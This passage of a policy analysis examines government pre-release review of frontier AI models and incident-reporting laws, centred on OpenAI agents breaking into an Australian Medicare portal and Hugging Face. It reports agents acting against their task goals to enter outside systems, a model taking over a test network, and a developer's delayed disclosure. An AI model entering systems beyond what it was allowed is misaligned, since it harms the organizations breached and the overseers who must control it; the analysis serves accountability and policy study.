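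Allies have depended on the United States in this way before. It deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China also built theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same reaction to AI. But a frontier model falls behind within months, whereas a navigation satellite stays useful for years. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a country that can just afford a leading model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to afford one in three years.

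They therefore advise smaller countries to combine several partial protections: negotiated guarantees of access, their own computers for running models, open-weight models in reserve, shared regional projects, trained people and ordinary good security. A guarantee of access can be broken, but a hospital network that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. By UK AISI's July estimate, such a model would be four to seven months behind the leading models, which is tolerable for a fallback used for a few weeks. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese government could restrict future ones.

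### British testing

UK AISI also needs developers' consent to test their models. Anthropic says UK AISI joined the US government and private testers in trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model launched. UK AISI's testing differs from the American review mainly in how much the public learns about it.

| | US voluntary review | June export order | UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
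| Can a developer refuse? | Yes, on paper | No | Yes |
| Who leads? | NSA, Treasury and CISA | Commerce Department | A civilian institute, with help from the NCSC |
| What is public? | The order, but not the framework or the tests | Neither the criteria nor the evidence | Many results, with the methods and their faults |
| Role in choosing early users | Chooses them with the developer | Exempted certain partners | None known |

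When UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken over its hardened network, it also disclosed a router mistake that had made the test easier, so readers could decide how much to discount the result. Nobody outside the American government can make that judgment about a classified benchmark. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments. CAISI still published results for two Chinese models in July, one of them jointly with UK AISI, so any such instruction either allowed assessments of foreign models or did not last.

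Publishing gives Britain influence but no control. As written, the license requirement of June 12 applied to the British officials who had just helped test Fable 5.

### What early access could achieve

Officials who get a model a month before release can find out what it does before they have to deal with attacks that use it. A month is long enough for serious testing. A median run by GPT-6 Astra on UK AISI's hardened network took 42.6 hours, so a dozen such runs would take about three weeks even if done one after another. But UK AISI needed five months to build that network, so reviewers can finish within the month only if they have prepared difficult tests before the model arrives.

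However, testing does not fix the flaws it finds. Before the program began, Glasswing's vendors typically took about 109 days to fix a reported flaw. Defenders therefore gain most if the partners' stage lasts for months or if officials pass on the flaws they find during the first 30 days, which they could do through Gold Eagle.

The government can also help AI companies choose better partners for early access. Anthropic picked large companies whose software reaches almost everyone. An intelligence agency may know that foreign hackers are already inside certain water utilities, which an AI company might not think to invite. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents early access for trusted partners as a way to strengthen the country's defenses.

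### Pressure, spying and favorites

De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable but objects to how the government does it. There was no framework until August, yet OpenAI had already held back a model on request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary route. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* predicted that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice. After June, a developer's lawyer would find it hard to advise a client to refuse.

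Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. De Mooy lists what such a process would need, including a written explanation of each decision, a right of appeal and yearly statistics on reviews. Once the time limit for a review expired, the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to stop it. None of this would require the NSA to reveal its tests, so protecting its methods is a weak reason to keep the rules secret.

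The NSA's part in the review raises the same conflict between spying and defense as its part in Gold Eagle. During the 30 days, the NSA would have a model that most defenders lack. An analyst testing whether the model can break into a widely used firewall might find a real flaw, and the agency could then want to keep it secret. The order calls for requirements on how the government may use a model but leaves their content to the framework, so the public can't tell whether they forbid such secrecy. The older equities process could apply to the flaw, but not to the model that found it. According to Axios, separate directives in June also required security agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster, so the reviewers are also future customers.

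Officials also gain power by choosing which partners get early access. About 100 organizations had it by August, De Mooy writes, and nobody had published the selection criteria. A security firm on the list can look for flaws in its customers' systems with a tool that its competitors cannot buy. The White House denies "picking winners and losers", a phrase that OpenAI's Fouad Matin used in April to criticize restricted releases. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned in comments to The Register of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

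Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Some observers therefore suspected that the Commerce Department had singled the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against that suspicion, since it shows that officials were worried about more than one company's models. But OpenAI got a request and a short delay, while Anthropic got a legal order that shut down a product already in use. Without a published standard, nobody can show whether this difference was due to the models, Anthropic's response to the warning, or the earlier dispute.

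### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force on "super intelligence," his preferred name for artificial intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the task force answers to him and his chief of staff, and that he did not say what authority it would have. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

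The group first met on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it set up three committees: reporting and response, led by Michael; critical infrastructure, led by Kupor; and law enforcement, led by Ferguson. It also commissioned a study of AI's risks, including those to cybersecurity. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

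CISA was one of the three lead agencies in the June order, but Geller described it as "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the task force. The head of an agency that manages federal hiring was chosen to lead the committee on critical infrastructure, even though CISA's main job is to help the companies that run that infrastructure. CISA's staff may still contribute at a lower level.

The task force has also taken charge of the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that Trump signed on September 29 with the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia and OpenAI's president. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. At a meeting on December 3, officials and the companies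 agreed that the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These commitments cover companies' own checks and do not change the June framework. An auditor could confirm that a company had shown a model to the government before sharing it with partners, but would need permission to read the framework to judge whether the company had followed it.

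## Reporting breaches and flaws to governments

Auditors can check a company's controls, but the people affected when those controls fail also need to be told. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website and the AI-model host Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the Australian government learned that its website had been breached only because OpenAI chose to send an email 83 days later.

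### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

Both break-ins happened while OpenAI was evaluating models with reduced safeguards. In June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending took non-public data from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, according to OpenAI, models taking cybersecurity tests acted against the goals of their tasks and entered other companies' systems.

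The Hugging Face dates below come mainly from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and from Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's report. The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
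|---|---|---|
| Entry | First recorded action July 9; main systems July 11 | June 19 in Australia, June 18 in the United States |
| Victim notices | By July 13, when it cuts off access | Never, until told |
| OpenAI knows | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By July 21 | September 10 |
| Authorities know | By July 16, from Hugging Face | September 11 to 19, one office after another |
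| Public knows | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | By September 24 |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days after it cut off the intruder. By then it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI publicly identified its models a day after tracing the attack to them, and a reporting law could hardly have made that disclosure faster.

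The earlier delay is more troubling. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites the company's technical report. A reporting deadline that starts when a company realizes what has happened does not help if the company isn't watching its models.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, during a search through billions of old test and training runs. At most 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have moved the email to August 15 or earlier, almost four weeks sooner, but the portal could still have been open to other intruders for the eight weeks before that.

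### The Australian hearing and the government's own delay

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform people "even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also confirmed OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, and agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

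Kwon's reason explains only part of the delay. OpenAI needed time to check whether the agent had seen patient records, and it reported in its email that it had found no evidence of this. But a short warning in August that the portal had a flaw would have let Services Australia start repairs while OpenAI finished checking. OpenAI could also have raised the matter in person when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister. They met about a week before the company formally told the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

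OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the flaw on September 19.

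The documents also show that officials tried to control when the public found out. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. This may have been ordinary caution, since the agency was still checking its logs, but it shows that a duty to tell the government does not ensure that the public hears quickly. The break-in was public by September 24, two weeks after the email, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

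OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organizations immediately and is reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, so a smaller developer might struggle to find its own incidents even if the law required it to report them.

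### What existing rules require

Governments already compel some kinds of reporting. The table gives the main terms of six laws, with those for China as of 2021.

| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's flaw rules, in force since September 2021 | Security flaws in its products | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2 days | Fines of up to 500,000 yuan |
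| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since September 2026 | Flaws in its products that attackers are using; severe incidents affecting a product's security | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| CIRCIA, United States, not yet in effect | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Subpoena, then court action |
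| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents with frontier models | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
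| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The Chinese and European rules on flaws differ most in what triggers a report. The vendor of the hypothetical hospital program learned of its open administrator page on January 14 and released a patch on April 14. China's rule would have required the vendor to describe the flaw to the ministry by January 16, so officials would have known about it for 88 days before customers could fix it. The Cyber Resilience Act would have required no report until the vendor learned that criminals were using the flaw, which happened after the patch was released.

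The European act still covers zero-days. Dozens of security experts objected in a 2023 open letter that governments would hold information about unpatched flaws and might use it for spying. The final text kept the 24-hour warning but lets a national team delay, on security grounds, sharing a report with other countries. Vendors also have some time to adjust, because the act's fines do not apply until December 2027.

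Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. The law has no practical effect until CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House on October 1, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under review on November 11. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

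CISA estimates that the 2024 draft rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors. It would exempt most small businesses but cover hospitals and some other organizations regardless of size. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House homeland security committee, called the draft "not good" because Congress had wanted one reporting rule, not another on top of dozens (Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026)). House appropriators, also led by Republicans, have urged CISA to finish the rule promptly.

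CIRCIA would fit the Hugging Face case better than the Medicare one because it requires the victim to report. If Hugging Face is large enough to be covered, it would have had to report the attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. It disclosed the attack publicly about that quickly without being required to. But a victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it, and CIRCIA would not have required OpenAI to report a break-in at another organization's agency just because it knew about it.

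The laws on AI developers apply to the right party, but they mostly cover more serious events. California's definition of a reportable incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that significantly raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in hurt nobody and probably falls outside this definition. The Hugging Face attack could arguably fall under the last category, although lawyers could dispute how much risk it showed.

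In Europe, a voluntary code of practice calls for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. It is less clear how the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model that mainly drove the July attack. None of the three AI laws expressly requires a developer to tell the organization its model broke into, although that organization needs the information most urgently. OpenAI said in September that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

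### Whether China's rule helps its spies

China's rule has attracted the most suspicion, because a ministry that learns of every flaw before it is patched could pass it to hackers who work for the state. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso used Chinese public documents to trace where the flaw reports go. The ministry shares them with the national computer emergency response center, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security company that has worked for the Chinese military.

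This is good evidence that intelligence officers can obtain the reports, but it does not show that they have used one in an attack. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* came closer to that claim, judging that a rise in zero-day attacks by groups in China "likely" reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but better detection or more investment in hacking could also explain the increase. Settling the question would require matching a particular report to a later attack, and the reports are secret.

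China has shown that it expects companies to report flaws to the government. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component that a vast number of programs use, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain Log4j. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. The engineer had followed the practice of coordinated disclosure, so the punishment gave other Chinese companies a reason to report flaws to the ministry first.

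Compulsory reporting has not stopped Chinese firms from publishing flaws in their own products. Mosk found that they published more after April 2026 than before, and that independent researchers kept finding flaws in those products. His data can't show what the firms would publish without the rule, or what officials did with a flaw in the weeks before publication.

American agencies face a similar temptation with the flaws they hold, and the concern about Gold Eagle's store of unpatched flaws applies to any such database. The Chinese rule makes the problem worse by covering flaws that nobody is attacking yet. When a company reports a flaw that criminals already use, the government gains less advantage from it, and a warning helps other potential victims more.

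### Evidence that companies delay bad news

Voluntary notification depends on companies reporting incidents that embarrass them. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully answer the allegation about executives.

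In the 2018 study *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne conclude that managers tend to hide the more serious attacks. They compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month of discovery, share prices fell by about 0.7 percent for disclosed attacks and 3.6 percent for withheld ones. Part of the larger fall might be investors punishing the concealment, and the data don't include attacks that never came out.

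Laws that force disclosure seem to help somewhat. In 2003, American states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses the states' different starting dates to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft resulting from breaches by about 6 percent. Because these laws warn victims directly, the estimate doesn't show how much would be achieved by reporting to a government agency, which would still have to do something useful with the report.

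The reporting duties on AI developers are too new to have been studied in the same way. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its emergency services office is due to publish the first anonymized summary of them in 2027.

### The case for voluntary reporting

Supporters of voluntary reporting worry that a legal duty would make companies say less. When a late or inaccurate report can bring a penalty, a lawyer is likely to write it. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) advises companies to rehearse for CIRCIA under the direction of outside counsel, so that attorney-client privilege protects what they learn. That is sensible legal advice, but CISA's analysts may learn more from an engineer who speaks freely about a strange log entry than from a form that lawyers have edited.

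Still, there is limited evidence that the voluntary system produces candor. Few organizations take part in CISA's automated exchange of threat data, despite the protections of the 2015 Sharing Act. CISA learns more from a hospital's guarded report than from no report. It could also keep voluntary channels open so that a hospital can discuss the details after filing a short compulsory notice.

Paperwork is a stronger objection for small organizations. The hypothetical hospital discovered the theft of its scans on June 3. Federal health privacy rules would normally give it up to 60 days to notify patients and the health department. CIRCIA could also require a report to CISA by June 6, while the few people available to write it are still trying to find out whether the intruder is in other systems. The draft rule accepts a report to another agency in some cases, but only if that agency has an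 information-sharing agreement with CISA, and CISA has given few details of its progress on those agreements.

A short first notice would remove much of the burden of reporting. The hospital could say that somebody had stolen scans through a file server, give the suspicious address, and promise more details later. A short notice also limits the harm from mistakes, provided that officials treat early facts as provisional. Requiring a long questionnaire within 72 hours would take staff away from responding to the intrusion and lead them to send CISA guesses.

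Some officials think 72 hours is already too slow. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI had cut the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. His starting figure is much higher than Mandiant's mean of 63 days for 2018, though the two may measure different things. If 10 hours is roughly right for the worst cases, the developer should warn the owner of the vulnerable system immediately and use the 72-hour deadline only for its report to the government.

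### Protection in return for prompt reports

A middle course is to require reports but protect companies that make them on time. CIRCIA partly does this by barring the report itself from use as evidence in a lawsuit and exempting it from freedom-of-information requests. This protection removes a reason to stay silent without excusing bad security, because patients could still sue over the theft itself, as under the 2015 Sharing Act.

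American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The reports go to NASA rather than to the regulator that punishes pilots, and NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. An AI incident office could also keep reports separate from enforcement and remove names, although removing OpenAI's name from a report about an attack on Hugging Face would not have done much to conceal its involvement.

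Australia is moving toward such a system. On November 10, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as decided, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only recommends that officials consider time limits and creates no duty to report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has said national standards due by the end of 2026 will set out how companies must notify the government, and he plans to introduce an AI safety bill in parliament in 2027.

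The plans also include a new regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from these penalties, according to Head Topics. Officials are also considering a criminal offense of failing to prevent a model from causing harm, which could weaken that protection. A company that suspects a crime in its logs has a strong reason to call its lawyers before reporting it, unless the law clearly defines what an early report protects the company from.

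OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone (ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). Their support weakens the argument that a reporting duty would be unworkable for large developers. It may also serve their interests, since the rule would also bind competitors who don't report now, and a company facing public anger has little to lose by agreeing.

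The Medicare case suggests some terms for such a rule. The developer would warn the affected organization as soon as it had good reason to suspect a break-in, and send a brief notice to a national office staffed day and night. Exploit details could stay with the affected organization and the software's vendor until a patch was ready, so that the government would not stockpile usable flaws. The developer would also have to keep records of its agents' actions and check them regularly. Otherwise, a company could avoid the reporting deadline by not looking for break-ins. In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before OpenAI had found the break-in.
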